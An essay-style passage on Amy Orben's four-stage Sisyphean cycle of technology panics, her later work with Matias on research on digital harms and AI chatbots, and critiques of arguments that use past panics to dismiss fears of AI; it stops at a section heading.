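# Orben's Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics and Its Use Against Fears of AI

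## The 2020 paper and its four-stage cycle

The Sisyphean cycle of technology panics is a model of how societies react to new technologies and why research on those technologies keeps starting over. The psychologist Amy Orben (2020) proposed it in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* to explain why alarm about smartphones and social media looks so much like earlier alarm about radio, comic books and television. Orben uses "technology panic" to mean a period in which much of the public worries intensely about a particular technology. The cycle is named after Sisyphus, whom the gods of Greek myth condemned to push a boulder up a hill forever, with the boulder rolling back down every time he reached the top. Some commentators now use histories of past technology panics to argue that fears of artificial intelligence (AI) will fade as well.

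Orben begins with a 1941 study by Mary Preston, an American pediatrician, of hundreds of children aged 6 to 16. Preston concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film, and wrote that many took in these stories "much as a chronic alcoholic does drink". The heavier consumers were more nervous and fearful, ate and slept worse, and had poorer general health.

Radio was then new to American homes. Orben puts the number of sets at 6,000 in 1922 and 44 million in 1940. The first figure is almost certainly too low. The Census Bureau's *Radio and Television Stations, Sets Produced, and Families With Sets* shows that American manufacturers produced about 100,000 sets in 1922 alone, and Caldwell (1950), in *Retail Radio Sales in the United States, 1922-1949*, gives 400,000 in use that year, including home-built ones. Growth was enormous on any count, and by 1940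 some 28.5 million families had a radio. But opinion about radio was less uniform than Preston's study suggests. Dennis (1998), in *Chills and thrills*, reviewed popular and scientific periodicals of the 1930s and 1940s and found that the possible harm of radio thrillers was one of the medium's most heavily publicized issues. Yet many experts writing in these periodicals thought the programs were harmless for most listeners, and perhaps good for them, though they had little research to support this view.

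### Where the paper came from

Orben, who was at the University of Cambridge when the paper came out, first set out the cycle in the introduction to a doctoral thesis on teenagers and digital technology. Researchers in the field were divided at the time. *Technology in Context*, from the Association for Psychological Science, recounts that Jean Twenge and colleagues had found rising depressive symptoms and suicide-related outcomes among American adolescents between 2009 and 2015, and thought it unlikely to be a coincidence that screens had spread at the same time. Teenagers who reported five or more hours of screen time a day were 66% more likely to report a suicide-related outcome than those who reported an hour or less.

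Orben's own results pointed to a much smaller link. Part of the thesis used specification curve analysis, which runs every defensible analysis of a dataset instead of picking one. Across three large datasets, Orben found median correlations between digital technology use and well-being of between −0.04 and −0.01. Wearing glasses had a more negative association with well-being than using digital technology did. Orben did not conclude that screens are harmless, and notes in the thesis that an average near zero can hide a group of teenagers whom social media hurts or helps. But after a decade of work and more than 80 competing reviews, researchers were still arguing over very simple questions, and in the 2020 paper Orben tries to explain why.

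The 2020 paper is conceptual. Orben argues from historical cases that illustrate a pattern, and interprets them with the help of historians, sociologists and philosophers of science. Orben did not systematically score the alarm that each technology caused or count how often the alarm proved right. Almost all the cases are media (novels, film, radio, comics, television, video games and social media), and the worry is almost always about children. The paper has no case studies of industrial chemicals, reactors or weapons.

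Others had noticed the pattern before Orben, and she does not claim to have discovered it. In 1935 Sidonie Gruenberg, director of the Child Study Association of America, described radio as the latest invader of the home, after the movies, the automobile, the telephone, the sensational newspaper and the "funnies". May Seagoe complained in 1951 that "we seem to go through the same stages" with each new medium. In *Historical Trends in Research on Children and the Media*, Wartella and Reeves (1985) found that scholars had asked similar questions about "effects" as each medium appeared. Orben adds an account of how the public, politicians and psychologists keep the pattern going, with each group getting something out of a panic and passing the problem on.

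### Stage 1: panic creation

Worry starts with the public, usually once a technology has spread widely and takes up a visible share of children's time. Wartella (2018), in *A Brief History of Children and Media Research*, points out that children tend to be early adopters and heavy users. Children reported spending about 10 hours a week on all media in 1934, and fifty years later they spent 14 hours and 40 minutes a week on television alone.

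Orben attributes panics largely to technological determinism, the view that technology is the main driver of social change and that society can do little to steer it, rather than to heavy use alone. The view is common, and Orben cites a 1998 book in which 53% of policymakers agreed that technology is an autonomous force that nobody can stop. People who hold this view expect a new device to affect all its users in the same way, which is why early talk about the internet swung between utopia and ruin. They also tend to blame the device for any social trend that worsens at the same time. Studies that find little effect rarely change their minds, because they can always reply that the true effects need more time to show.

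The other ingredient is moral panic, the sociologist Stanley Cohen's term for a rapid rise in concern about a person, group or thing that people see as a threat to society's values. In Cohen's 1972 account, the threat is stereotyped, and editors, religious leaders and politicians denounce it and offer cures. The people supposedly in danger are usually children, women or immigrants rather than the powerful, and the critics who raise the alarm appear immune to the thing they fear. Orben thinks moral panic explains why people become so concerned about a technology but leaves out much of the system that brings the concern back each time.

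Comic books show how the two combine. Their average monthly circulation in the United States rose from about 17 million copies in 1940 to 68 million in 1953, according to estimates in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Comic Books and Juvenile Delinquency* (1955). Juvenile delinquency seemed to be rising too. In *Seduction of the Innocent*, the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham (1954) linked delinquency to "crime comics", by which he meant any comic depicting crime, whatever the setting. He wrote that their "chronic stimulation, temptation and seduction" contributed to many children's maladjustment. The sociologist C. Wright Mills praised the book in the *New York Times*. In a Gallup poll of November 1954, reproduced in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Television and Juvenile Delinquency* (1956), 70% of adults put at least part of the blame for teenage crime on crime and horror comics. Parents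 now had something concrete to blame for a frightening trend, and many wrote to the Senate.

### Stage 2: political outsourcing

A politician who takes up a technology panic can side with children against an industry and easily win headlines. Orben cites the argument that blaming a medium may also let politicians avoid much harder subjects, such as racial justice, economic opportunity and the quality of schools. They then fund or commission research, which reassures voters and leaves scientists with the difficult work of finding out whether the technology does harm and what to do about it.

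Orben's example from the comics years is Estes Kefauver, who she says led a House subcommittee's investigation of the original Superman series in 1954, became well known for it and ultimately ran for president. Several of these details are wrong. Kefauver was a senator, and the subcommittee was a Senate one. The transcript of its first comics hearing in New York, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Juvenile Delinquency (Comic Books)* (1954), shows Robert Hendrickson of New Jersey presiding on April 21, with Kefauver present as a member. Hendrickson remained chairman until December 13, and Kefauver submitted the subcommittee's report the following March. The inquiry covered only crime and horror titles, about a fifth of the industry's output. Kefauver was also already famous by then. According to The Pop History Dig, his hearings on organized crime, which began in May 1950, had drawn a large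 national television audience. A House subcommittee did investigate radio and television programs in 1952, which may explain the confusion about the chamber.

Orben's general point about publicity still holds after the correction. According to Crisis of Innocence's *Senate Sub-Committee Hearings*, broadcasters carried the April hearings nationally by radio and at least partly on television, so every senator on the panel had an audience. The charge of scapegoating fits less well. The senators wrote that delinquency had many causes and that they were not looking for a single one, although they thought it could "scarcely be questioned" that the mass media were a significant factor.

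The senators handled the question of harm roughly as Orben's model predicts. They sent sample comics to psychiatrists and psychologists for an opinion. The Senate Judiciary Committee reported substantial but not unanimous agreement that crime and horror comics might encourage delinquency in children who were already disturbed or delinquent, and it called on educational and welfare agencies to help carry out the missing research. It urged the industry to remove potentially harmful material without waiting for the results. Orben credits Wertham's work with helping to bring about restrictive legislation. The subcommittee itself said it was not proposing censorship, and the publishers' trade association adopted its own code on October 26, 1954, months before the senators reported.

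### Stage 3: wheel reinvention

Studying a technology that frightens the public brings researchers grants, press coverage and prestige, along with a real chance of helping vulnerable people. But they lack a shared theory to start from. Orben draws on the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn, who held that in a field without an agreed framework each researcher has to "build his field anew from its foundations". Researchers therefore can't use findings about radio to form firm expectations about television. Rival camps form, as they did over violent video games, and they have no common standard for settling their differences.

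Even so, research on each technology tends to follow the same path. Researchers begin by treating the technology as one thing and children as one audience, and look for a single feared outcome, such as anxiety from radio, maladjustment from comics, aggression from video games or depression from smartphones. Orben calls this the causationist standpoint. It assumes that all children react in the same way and that the effect is big enough to matter beside everything else in a child's life. Researchers seldom test either assumption directly.

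Researchers then ask whether effects differ by age, sex or temperament, and after that whether the content matters more than the medium. Later studies look at why children use the technology, how their parents step in, and whether unhappiness leads to more use as well as resulting from it. Part of Orben's thesis is research of this later kind. Orben followed the same young people over several years and found that a rise in a person's social media use predicted slightly lower life satisfaction a year later, and that a fall in life satisfaction predicted slightly more social media use. But when another technology becomes popular, a new group of researchers goes back to asking what it does to all children.

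None of these refinements is new. In 1933, researchers in the Payne Fund studies of film were already asking whether its effects depended on age, gender, past experience and predisposition. Two decades later, Wertham made broad causal claims about comics. The Senate's report was more careful in one respect, since it treated well-adjusted children separately from those with existing antisocial tendencies, but the senators had few studies to draw on and said more specific research was needed.

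Comics don't fit this part of the cycle well, though. Orben acknowledges that scientists played only a small part in the debates over radio and comic books. Dennis likewise found that psychologists showed little interest in radio violence, and put significant effort into studying media violence only after the arrival of television and of social learning theory in the early 1960s. The large, repetitive research effort that Orben describes therefore applies mainly to television and later technologies. Considerably fewer technologies went through all four stages than caused alarm.

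### Stage 4: no progress, new panic

By this point policymakers have paid for research that is too slow and too divided to guide them. In Orben's account, the panic usually ends when another technology arrives. The old one has become an ordinary part of life, the pressure on politicians to regulate it eases, and most people forget the studies. Scholars disagree about how quickly interest in an older medium fades. Wartella and Reeves thought that it drops quickly or disappears, while Jeanne Meadowcroft and Daniel McDonald argued in 1986 that it fades more slowly.

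Attention then turned from comics to television. The United States had seven television stations in 1946; by May 1955 it had more than 400, and about 33 million sets. The Senate subcommittee held its last comics hearing on June 4, 1954 and its first television hearing the next day. In its report on television, excerpted in History Matters' *The Constant Reiteration of Horror and Violence*, the subcommittee judged crime programs "potentially much more injurious" to children than films, radio or comic books. The senators reasoned that a child had to find and buy a comic, but could watch television just by turning a knob. Gruenberg had made nearly the same complaint about radio in 1935, saying that no lock could keep it out. The senators again conceded that no conclusive study existed, and mentioned a two-year inquiry that the Nuffield Foundation had just begun in London.

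For a while people worried about both comics and television, and the fear of comics faded only gradually as television took over. The Gallup poll that found 70% of adults blaming comics also found 70% blaming crime programs on television and radio. Adolescent aggression did not go away, and in later decades people blamed it on video games, music lyrics and YouTube.

### How the old worries ended

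In Orben's reading of the record, good evidence did not calm people down, so the end of a panic doesn't show whether the danger was real. British researchers under Hilde Himmelweit found that television neither made children more aggressive nor dominated their lives. An American task force nevertheless later named television violence as a major contributory factor in the country's violence, and as late as 1989 an editorial in *Pediatrics* warned doctors against playing down television's influence merely because the literature lacked straightforward, statistically validated research. Orben says that evidence did not relieve concern about radio, comics, video games or social media either. Instead, "society simply moves on" to worrying about something newer.

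So the fading of a panic does not show that it was mistaken. People can stop worrying about a harmful technology because they have got used to it or because something else has caught their attention. Cohen allowed for this in the original account of moral panics, in which a panic may "submerge" as well as disappear. There is a serious case against Wertham, whose evidence Carol Tilley examined in an article on the "falsifications that helped condemn comics". But her article came out in 2012, 58 years after his book and long after comics had stopped frightening anyone in power. Her findings count against Wertham's claims whether or not parents still fear comics.

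By the same reasoning, a worry that nobody ever answered may still have been baseless, so each case needs its own evidence. Orben does not assume that the next alarm will be false. Near the end of the paper, Orben writes that technologies harmful enough to need curbing may not exist yet, but that in an age of innovation "it is just a matter of time until they are" invented.

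## Why evidence comes too late, and what Orben proposes

If a technology harmful enough to need curbing is only a matter of time, somebody has to recognize it before it becomes widespread. Orben doubts that today's scientists and politicians would manage this, so her 2020 paper is a poor source of reassurance. But the paper isn't a warning about AI in particular, because she doesn't say what the harmful technology will be or when it will come.

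### Five ways to judge a technology

Orben discusses five ways a policymaker could evaluate a technology, drawn from the communication scholar Cees Hamelink, and finds fault with all of them. Retrospective evaluation means learning from earlier technologies, but the past is often too different from the future to predict what a new one will do. Formative evaluation means testing products as they come onto the market, but innovation moves too fast for the testers. Two other ways are estimating risks and weighing costs against benefits, but nobody can put reliable probabilities on technological events. Prospective evaluation, or forecasting, has a very poor record.

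That leaves summative evaluation, in which researchers measure a technology's impact on particular groups as quickly as they can. Governments now mostly rely on this approach, but it is slow. Hamelink observed that by the time researchers close one gap in society's understanding of a technology, another has opened.

The verdict on retrospective evaluation is slightly at odds with the rest of the paper. Orben also writes that new technologies are more similar to their predecessors than different, and wants researchers to carry findings forward from one to the next. The two claims are compatible if old research can help scientists ask better questions about a new technology but not predict how dangerous it will be. On that reading, the paper is little help to anyone who wants to predict the effects of AI from what happened with comic books.

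### Acting early without banning

Summative evaluation fails because of Collingridge's dilemma, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it easily but can't foresee its effects, so any control looks arbitrary. Once the effects are visible, other technologies and institutions have adjusted to the technology, and control has become "very difficult, expensive and slow". Orben's example is the British attempt to keep children away from online pornography through age verification. Because the internet was already part of everyday life, the plan meant building databases of people's identities and other extremely sensitive information. Waiting for proof therefore makes a technology harder to control, which also counts against proposals to delay AI laws until the panic subsides.

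One response is the precautionary principle, which lets a government restrict a technology before anyone has proved harm. The technology's provider then has to show that it is safe. Wertham argued for a version of this in 1954, when he compared raising children to gardening and said that a good gardener sprays the whole field instead of looking for the fault in one sick plant. Orben objects that the principle is extreme and laborious, that it could hold back useful technologies, and that its supporters focus so much on harms that they often leave out the benefits.

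The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who is alarmed about social media, disagrees. In After Babel's *Why Some Researchers Think I'm Wrong About Social Media and Mental Illness*, he argues that skeptics demand the standard of proof of a criminal trial, when a product safety decision needs much less. He adds that if the alarm proves mistaken, the harm from having acted on it is "minimal and reversible". His argument depends heavily on this second claim, which isn't obviously true. Holly Bear, who studies young people's mental health at Oxford, points out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to speculation of a ban on social media for under-16s* that some of the most vulnerable children find support and information online, which a ban could take away.

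Orben agrees with Haidt more than her objections suggest. She accepts that policymakers will never be fully informed when they decide, and that good evidence may arrive too late to use. Governments therefore have to act under uncertainty, and she wants them to choose policies they can reverse. She calls this "evidence-focused" policy, as opposed to policy that waits for complete evidence. Following Collingridge, Orben suggests that regulators favor technologies that are easy to correct. They might require a product to stay flexible, or prefer several competing technologies to a monopoly even when that costs more.

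She also borrows Collingridge's idea of a science court. A panel of academics and other experts on a particular technology would hear the arguments, judge the existing evidence and recommend a policy without waiting for scientists to agree. Some researchers would make these early recommendations, and others would monitor the results so that the government could revise the policy. Orben admits that such structural change is hard to achieve, and spends the rest of the paper on what researchers could do themselves.

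### UnITED, applied to companion chatbots

Researchers could start by building theories that still apply when the technology changes. Some already study affordances, meaning the activities that a technology makes possible, and others study which activities it displaces. A finding about what happens when a medium displaces sleep, for example, might hold for both television and phones. Neither approach is widely used, and Orben expects funders who want practical problems solved to be reluctant to pay for long-term theory.

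Orben also suggests skipping the early stage in which researchers ask what a whole technology does to all children. She offers the UnITED framework for this, whose five parts are unique use, individual, time frame, effect size and direction. She recommends combining it with shared data, large collaborations and preregistration, in which researchers publish their analysis plan before they see the results.

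Under "unique use", a researcher asking whether companion chatbots make teenagers lonelier could not measure AI use in general. Radesky, Bragg and Hiniker, in *Risks and Consequences of Children's Use of Social AI*, write that social AI is distinctive because its interface imitates human social behavior, including emotional support, constant agreement and sexual role-play. The researcher could pick constant agreement and propose a mechanism, perhaps that it makes real friends seem like hard work. In a survey by the JED Foundation, a youth mental health organization, 57% of middle and high school students used AI when they felt sad, stressed, lonely or overwhelmed, but only 12% used it for friendship or companionship, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who our children talk to at night* (2026). A study of the larger group would mostly be about something other than companions.

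Under "individual", researchers have to specify which teenagers they mean. Sandle (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support*, reports that nearly 3% of surveyed adolescents in England had turned to chatbots for mental health support, and that use was markedly higher among marginalized and vulnerable young people. An average across all teenagers would mainly describe people who never use chatbots this way. Researchers must also decide whether to compare users with non-users or to test whether the same teenager becomes lonelier after using an AI companion more than usual.

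Whether AI appears to help or harm could depend on the time frame. A late-night conversation with a chatbot might ease loneliness within minutes, while a year of such conversations might take the place of friends. Few studies could detect the long-term effect, because the literature on AI consists mostly of cross-sectional studies, single-session studies and theoretical papers, according to *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026).

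Researchers have to explain why an effect of the size they found matters. A correlation of 0.04 between AI companion use and loneliness, the size of the larger links in Orben's thesis, could be statistically significant in a large survey, but it would account for less than 0.2% of the variation in loneliness among teenagers.

The evidence so far does not establish the direction of causation. Students in the JED survey who turned to AI for companionship reported more loneliness, anxiety and depression, but as Nonalgorithmic notes, children who are already struggling may be more likely to use chatbots.

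After all five steps, the question might be whether, among 13- to 15-year-olds, a month of heavier than usual use of an always-agreeable companion predicts a noticeable rise in loneliness six months later, and whether loneliness predicts heavier use in turn. Different teams could answer that and compare results. But a regulator needs answers to dozens of such questions, about products that keep changing. A UK government research commission that Orben directed advised ministers to prioritize experiments and natural experiments if they wanted causal evidence within two to three years. Chatbots spread faster than that, so better study design alone can't make the evidence keep up. The share of young people using chatbots for mental health advice rose from about one in eight to about one in five in a single year, according to RAND's *Teens Are Turning to Chatbots for Mental Health Help* (2026).

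### The 2025 paper and a second loop

In April 2025 Orben and J. Nathan Matias, who leads the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, returned to the problem in "Fixing the science of digital technology harms", published in *Science*. In the University of Cambridge's account of the paper, they describe a loop that begins when technology companies underfund research on the safety of their products. This leaves the work to independent scientists with little money and poor access to data, who can't produce good causal evidence in time. Without that evidence, governments struggle to regulate, and companies that expect no regulation have even less reason to pay for safety research.

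Orben and Matias argue that companies also use the delay, pointing to the lack of hard evidence when they resist new rules, much as oil and chemical companies did. Some executives have allegedly refused to commit substantial resources to safety without certain causal evidence, which they also decline to fund. Companies can also be slow to hand over data. Ian Russell wanted to know what part online platforms had played in the death of his 14-year-old daughter Molly, and companies took years to give a British coroner's court the data about her last months, according to Consumer Reports' *Bad If True*.

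The evidence comes too late in both of Orben's loops, but for different reasons. In the 2020 loop, the public panics and politicians hand the problem to psychologists, who start again from nothing. Companies barely feature, except as something for politicians to stand up to, and most of the remedies are changes to how psychologists work. In the 2025 loop, companies are mainly at fault, and no panic is needed, since a firm can leave a product unstudied whether or not parents fear it. If the company holds the data, a lack of published evidence of harm is only weak evidence that the product is safe.

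Part of the shift reflects changing circumstances. Orben and Matias write that by 2025 companies were distributing generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) to millions of people before completing basic safety tests. Data had also become harder to get. *From Social Media to Artificial Intelligence* (Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues, 2025) mentions concerns that platforms were removing or heavily restricting the interfaces through which researchers collect data. But the 2020 diagnosis still applies, because psychologists could waste even excellent data on vague questions.

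Two of the 2025 remedies deal directly with speed. Incident registries would let the public report harms as they happen, as people already do with polluted waterways and car crashes. Officials could also add the involvement of AI to existing records of deaths or domestic violence. Registries might suit personalized products especially well, because a population survey can miss a harm that affects only a small group. A report doesn't prove that the product caused the harm. Consumer Reports describes a related "Bad if true" list, on which possible harms would move up, down or off as evidence came in, so that scientists would know what to study first.

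Minimum viable evidence is a lower threshold of evidence at which people may start testing protective measures. Orben says designers and scientists now often need causal evidence of harm before they may test a remedy, even though the test could help locate the harm. Under the new system, the search for causal evidence and the testing of remedies would happen at the same time. Panels of affected people, members of the public or a science court would set the threshold, and would lower it for a company that obstructed independent research and kept its own safety testing secret.

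### Orben on AI, and the cycle as a guide to research

Orben's main statements on AI come from this 2025 work. She urged scientists and policymakers to repair the system before AI exposes society further to "the risks of unchecked technological change". She is concerned about products that companies release to the public untested. Neither the 2020 paper nor the Cambridge account of the 2025 one raises or dismisses the possibility that AI could cause human extinction.

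In 2026 Orben's public work centered on social media. NPR (2026) interviewed her in June, when the UK announced a ban on social media for children under 16. The interests she declared to the Science Media Centre (2026) include helping to lead a trial in Bradford that reduces young people's social media use, and advising on the evaluation of Australia's age limit. The Australian work is close to the role she gave researchers in her 2020 paper, which was to check a policy after a government had adopted it.

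Other psychologists, Mansfield and colleagues, have used Orben's cycle to plan research on AI. They looked for what had gone wrong in 25 prominent reviews of technology and young people's mental health. Almost all of the 12 systematic reviews rated the quality of the studies they covered, but only four used those ratings in their main conclusions. Mansfield and colleagues warn that asking children how many hours a day they spend with AI would repeat the mistakes of screen-time research. They would first interview and observe children to find out which kinds of AI they meet, then run experiments where these are ethical and practical. They also want research questions that don't assume all AI is a problem. Otherwise, they warn, researchers could have to start again in ten years.

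Early research on AI already repeats some of the faults of research on older technologies. Hopelab, which works on young people's well-being, commissioned a review of all 82 peer-reviewed studies of adolescents and AI published between 2020 and 2025. Most were about education, fewer than 15% addressed mental health, and none examined effects on the developing brain. Researchers were working in isolation, with different definitions and tools, so nobody could combine their findings. One researcher described the work as "already outdated and still under review". They were reinventing the wheel much as Orben described, although they noticed it far sooner than their predecessors did with social media.

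### The objection to lower thresholds

Critics fear that a lower threshold for evidence would encourage governments to act on weak evidence, as they have often done already. From 2011 to 2021, South Korea barred children under 16 from online gaming platforms between midnight and 6 a.m., with civil and criminal penalties for platforms that didn't comply, even though research suggested that the law had no effect. Mansfield and colleagues give this as one of several examples, and warn that rules based on insufficient or misread evidence can do harm. Dennis Ougrin of Queen Mary University of London told the Science Media Centre that policies affecting millions of young people need supporting evidence, and that for a social media ban "we do not yet have that evidence".

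Orben and Matias can answer that their threshold determines when testing may begin. Crossing it wouldn't establish that a product is harmful or justify a permanent ban. Consumer Reports adds that scientists would keep high standards of evidence for questions that need conclusive answers, and that pooling reports would make people less likely to rush to a conclusion after one study.

The answer works well for a small trial, such as making a companion chatbot less flattering for a random half of its teenage users. It works less well for a national law, which covers everyone and leaves researchers no obvious comparison group. The threshold for secretive companies is easier to defend as an incentive to share data than as a scientific judgment, because a firm that hides its data may still have a harmless product.

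The UK has already set a minimum age of 18 for romantic and sexually simulative chatbots. In comments published by the University of Oxford (2026), Oxford researcher Madeline Reinecke called this a reasonable step but thought it covered only a small part of the risks that most concern young people. Bear advised designing the social media ban so that researchers can test it as it rolls out, and the same advice would suit this rule. Somebody also has to act on the results, which can take years, as with South Korea's gaming curfew, which lasted ten.

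## How past panics are used to argue against fears of AI

Orben wants governments to act early, with reversible measures. Most people who bring up past panics in arguments about AI want governments to hold back, and few of them cite her.

### Who cites Orben on AI

Few works about AI from 2023 to 2026 seem to use the 2020 paper directly. Mansfield and colleagues used it to plan research. In the newsletter article *It Was Never the Tech*, Hayden uses it to connect generative AI with Socrates's worry that writing would weaken memory, but also asks what is different this time. Future, a magazine published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, explained the cycle in an article about social media.

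In the most thorough application of Orben's cycle, *The next media-fueled moral technology panic* (2025), the Amsterdam communication researchers Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues asked whether ChatGPT had set off the cycle's first stage in the Netherlands. They analyzed 2,056 Dutch news articles from January to October 2023 and repeatedly surveyed a panel of adults. The share who had heard of ChatGPT rose from 56% to 88%, but alarm did not rise. The proportion of negative sentences about ChatGPT in the news fell, and the panel's average rating of its effect on society moved only from 3.58 to 3.59, on a scale from 1 (will make society worse) to 7 (will make it better).

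Dubèl and colleagues offer three explanations. ChatGPT may be unusual because it mainly affects skilled workers, while past panics centered on children. Journalists and politicians may have learned to respond more calmly, or the panic may not have started by October 2023. The researchers asked about ChatGPT's effect on society in general, so their results are only weak evidence about fears of more powerful AI.

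People who use past panics to argue against fears of AI mostly rely on a different account from Orben's. In May 2023, Patrick Grady and Daniel Castro described a four-stage "Tech Panic Cycle" in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*. They wrote it for the Center for Data Innovation, part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. The Center's 2023 edition does not include Orben's paper among its 134 references. The cycle comes from Castro and Alan McQuinn's 2015 ITIF report on privacy fears, published five years before Orben's paper.

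A year later, *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) reproduced Grady and Castro's diagram, again without citing Orben. Its definition of "technopanic" comes from a 2013 article by Thierer, now an analyst at the R Street Institute, who used the word for an intense public, political and academic response to a new medium or technology. That definition doesn't imply that the response is mistaken, and Weiss-Blatt and colleagues concede that AI "can pose real threats" and that many of its critics are levelheaded. But the 2013 article's title pairs technopanics with "threat inflation", and people who use the word usually mean that the threat is exaggerated.

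Some psychologists claim that history refutes such fears. *Avoiding Irrelevance*, a paper on technophobia in psychology whose abstract does not mention AI, asserts that once most people have adopted a technology, early concerns turn out to be "overinflated and then inaccurate". Orben claims only that people stop worrying without having settled the question.

### Past fears failed, so this one probably will

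The simplest argument is that fears of AI are probably wrong because new technologies have regularly provoked fears of disaster, those fears have nearly always proved wrong, and AI resembles the earlier technologies in the ways that matter.

Grady and Castro use the history of printed books, recorded sound and film to argue against fears of AI. Newspapers blamed novels for suicides and murders in the nineteenth century, and jazz for killings in the 1920s. A Heidelberg physician blamed jazz for tooth decay. In a section called "This Time Is Not Different", Grady and Castro answer people who say that AI is unlike anything before it. Their example is Tristan Harris, a critic of social media, who said in a 2020 documentary that nobody got upset when bicycles appeared, although newspapers had claimed that bicycles drove people insane.

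Harris was wrong about the history, but that doesn't settle whether AI resembles a bicycle. On that question, Grady and Castro rely on their 2023 view that ChatGPT was only parroting existing text, a description that was rough then and is less accurate now. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues, who otherwise follow Grady and Castro closely, admit that the backlash against AI is "unprecedented". Neither Facebook's critics nor Mark Zuckerberg said that its products might endanger the human race. If the alarm about AI is of a new kind, earlier alarms are a weaker guide to it.

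Grady and Castro's cases also include more intervention than their conclusion suggests. As British Home Secretary, Herbert Samuel blamed films for juvenile delinquency in 1916, but in 1932 he told Parliament that they prevented more crime than they caused. By then British censors had been cutting and banning films for nearly twenty years. American musicians went back to making records after their union won them royalties. Grady and Castro accept that society and markets often adapted to reduce the risks. Some of the feared harms may therefore have been avoided partly because people acted on their fears, so the fact that those harms didn't happen is a poor reason to ignore the next fear.

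They also misread one of their sources. To show that opinion was turning in favor of film, they quote Henry James Forman's *Our Movie Made Children* (1933), an alarmed popular summary of the Payne Fund studies.

In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, James Lewis treats alarm about AI as one more in a long line of mistaken panics. Most of his examples aren't about new technologies. They include a 1964 prediction of famine, warnings in the 1970s that the Earth could not support 4 billion people, and a 2019 prediction that the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions. Lewis replies that Covid-19 killed 7 million in three years, but that figure covers only reported deaths. The World Health Organization estimated about 14.9 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021 alone, so the pandemic warning was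 much closer to the truth than he allows.

Lewis makes an exception for nuclear weapons, which he considers the only technology ever built that could cause an existential catastrophe. He adds that governments reduced this risk by dismantling warheads. By his own account, then, one fear of extinction was reasonable, and acting on it helped.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, has compared fears of AI with the fears that coffee once aroused. The comparison persuades only people who already think AI is about as harmless as coffee. In *Don't panic! It's always been like this!*, Kitson (2026) gives a closer precedent from the 1940s, when newspapers called the first electronic computers a "controlled monster" that might soon become "the monster in control". The newspapers were wrong about the computers of the 1940s, but the worry was about what such machines would lead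 to.

Kitson also writes that overblown panic comes with "any new technology", but this is false. Andrew Heisel, in a *New York Times* article excerpted in Currier (2026), went through more than 40,000 newspaper articles from the telephone's first 30 years and found no evidence of panic. If some technologies cause no panic, alarm isn't an automatic reaction to novelty. It might reflect something about the technology, or only who uses it and who feels threatened.

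The historical record is most useful on jobs, because people have often predicted mass unemployment and economists can check what happened. In *Don't Panic*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, Higgins (2026) points out that most people worked on farms 150 years ago and that the mechanization of farming did not leave them permanently unemployed. Lewis makes a similar argument and says John Maynard Keynes noted in 1930 that fears of automation had proved wrong every time. But Keynes's essay warned of "technological unemployment", though he expected it to be temporary.

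Peter Cappelli of the Wharton School gave probably the strongest recent version of the argument in Fortune in February 2026. He relied on the record of AI itself, which makes his case harder to dismiss than one built on novels and jazz. People had been predicting for three years that language models would take over large numbers of jobs, yet by 2025 it was hard to find examples. Layoffs that companies attributed to AI looked at best like bets on what it would do later, and even Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had spoken of "AI washing". Cappelli thought the new panic of 2026 rested on new claims rather than new evidence. He attributed the pattern to scientists speculating publicly about what an invention could do and vendors then exaggerating it to sell products.

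This is good evidence against the prediction that the jobs would be gone by 2025. It is weaker evidence against predictions of later losses, since both sides would expect three years of small effects if companies need time to reorganize. It also has no bearing on whether AI could escape human control.

### The alarm pays, so it is weak evidence

Critics of AI alarm also point to what people gain by spreading it. If newspapers, campaigners and companies all benefit from alarm whether or not AI is dangerous, the public would hear plenty of it either way, so the amount of alarm is weak evidence of how dangerous AI is.

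The reasoning is sound, though limited. Evidence should raise someone's estimate of a danger only to the extent that the evidence is more likely if the danger is real than if it isn't. If alarm were equally likely either way, hearing it should not change the estimate.

Weiss-Blatt and colleagues distinguish two motives for spreading fear of AI. "Panic-as-a-Business" describes campaigners who say that AI will wipe out humanity and that all resources should go to preventing it. By their account, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, had spent nearly half a billion dollars on developing talent to work on the problem. "AI Panic Marketing" describes companies that advertise the power of their products by calling them dangerous. For example, the *New York Times* published a profile of Anthropic's worried staff on the day the company launched its chatbot Claude 2. The press also has a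 motive, because frightening stories can attract more readers. An editor at the *Guardian* said that its article on worst-case scenarios for AI had five times as many readers as its article on best cases.

Their strongest evidence concerns the open letter of March 2023 that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec interviewed early signatories and found that most did not share the letter's apocalyptic concerns. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi, who signed it, "disagreed with almost every line". Counting every signature as support for the view that AI might end humanity therefore overstates that support.

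Writers were still making this case in 2026. In *AI alarmism is all too human*, Pitcher (2026) says that whenever AI drops out of the news, someone from the industry claims it will kill everyone, and he links this to the industry's need for investment. The Washington Examiner's *The AI 'job apocalypse' that never came* suggests a different motive. It says that when Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicts that AI will eliminate half of entry-level jobs, he invites regulation that large companies can afford and startups can't.

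One reply is that many independent experts are worried too. CSIS's *A Real Risk for Artificial Intelligence* anticipates this by comparing fears of AI with the fear of witchcraft in the seventeenth century, which many elites and experts endorsed. The comparison shows that experts can be wrong together, but it isn't evidence that they are wrong about AI. The motives also don't fit everyone. Geoffrey Hinton, whom Weiss-Blatt and colleagues quote among the alarmed, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks.

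Discounting the alarm about AI leaves the danger as likely as it seemed before anyone raised the alarm. Someone who already had technical reasons to worry still has them. The same discount applies to reassurance from companies that would rather avoid regulation.

### Laws made in a panic are bad, so wait

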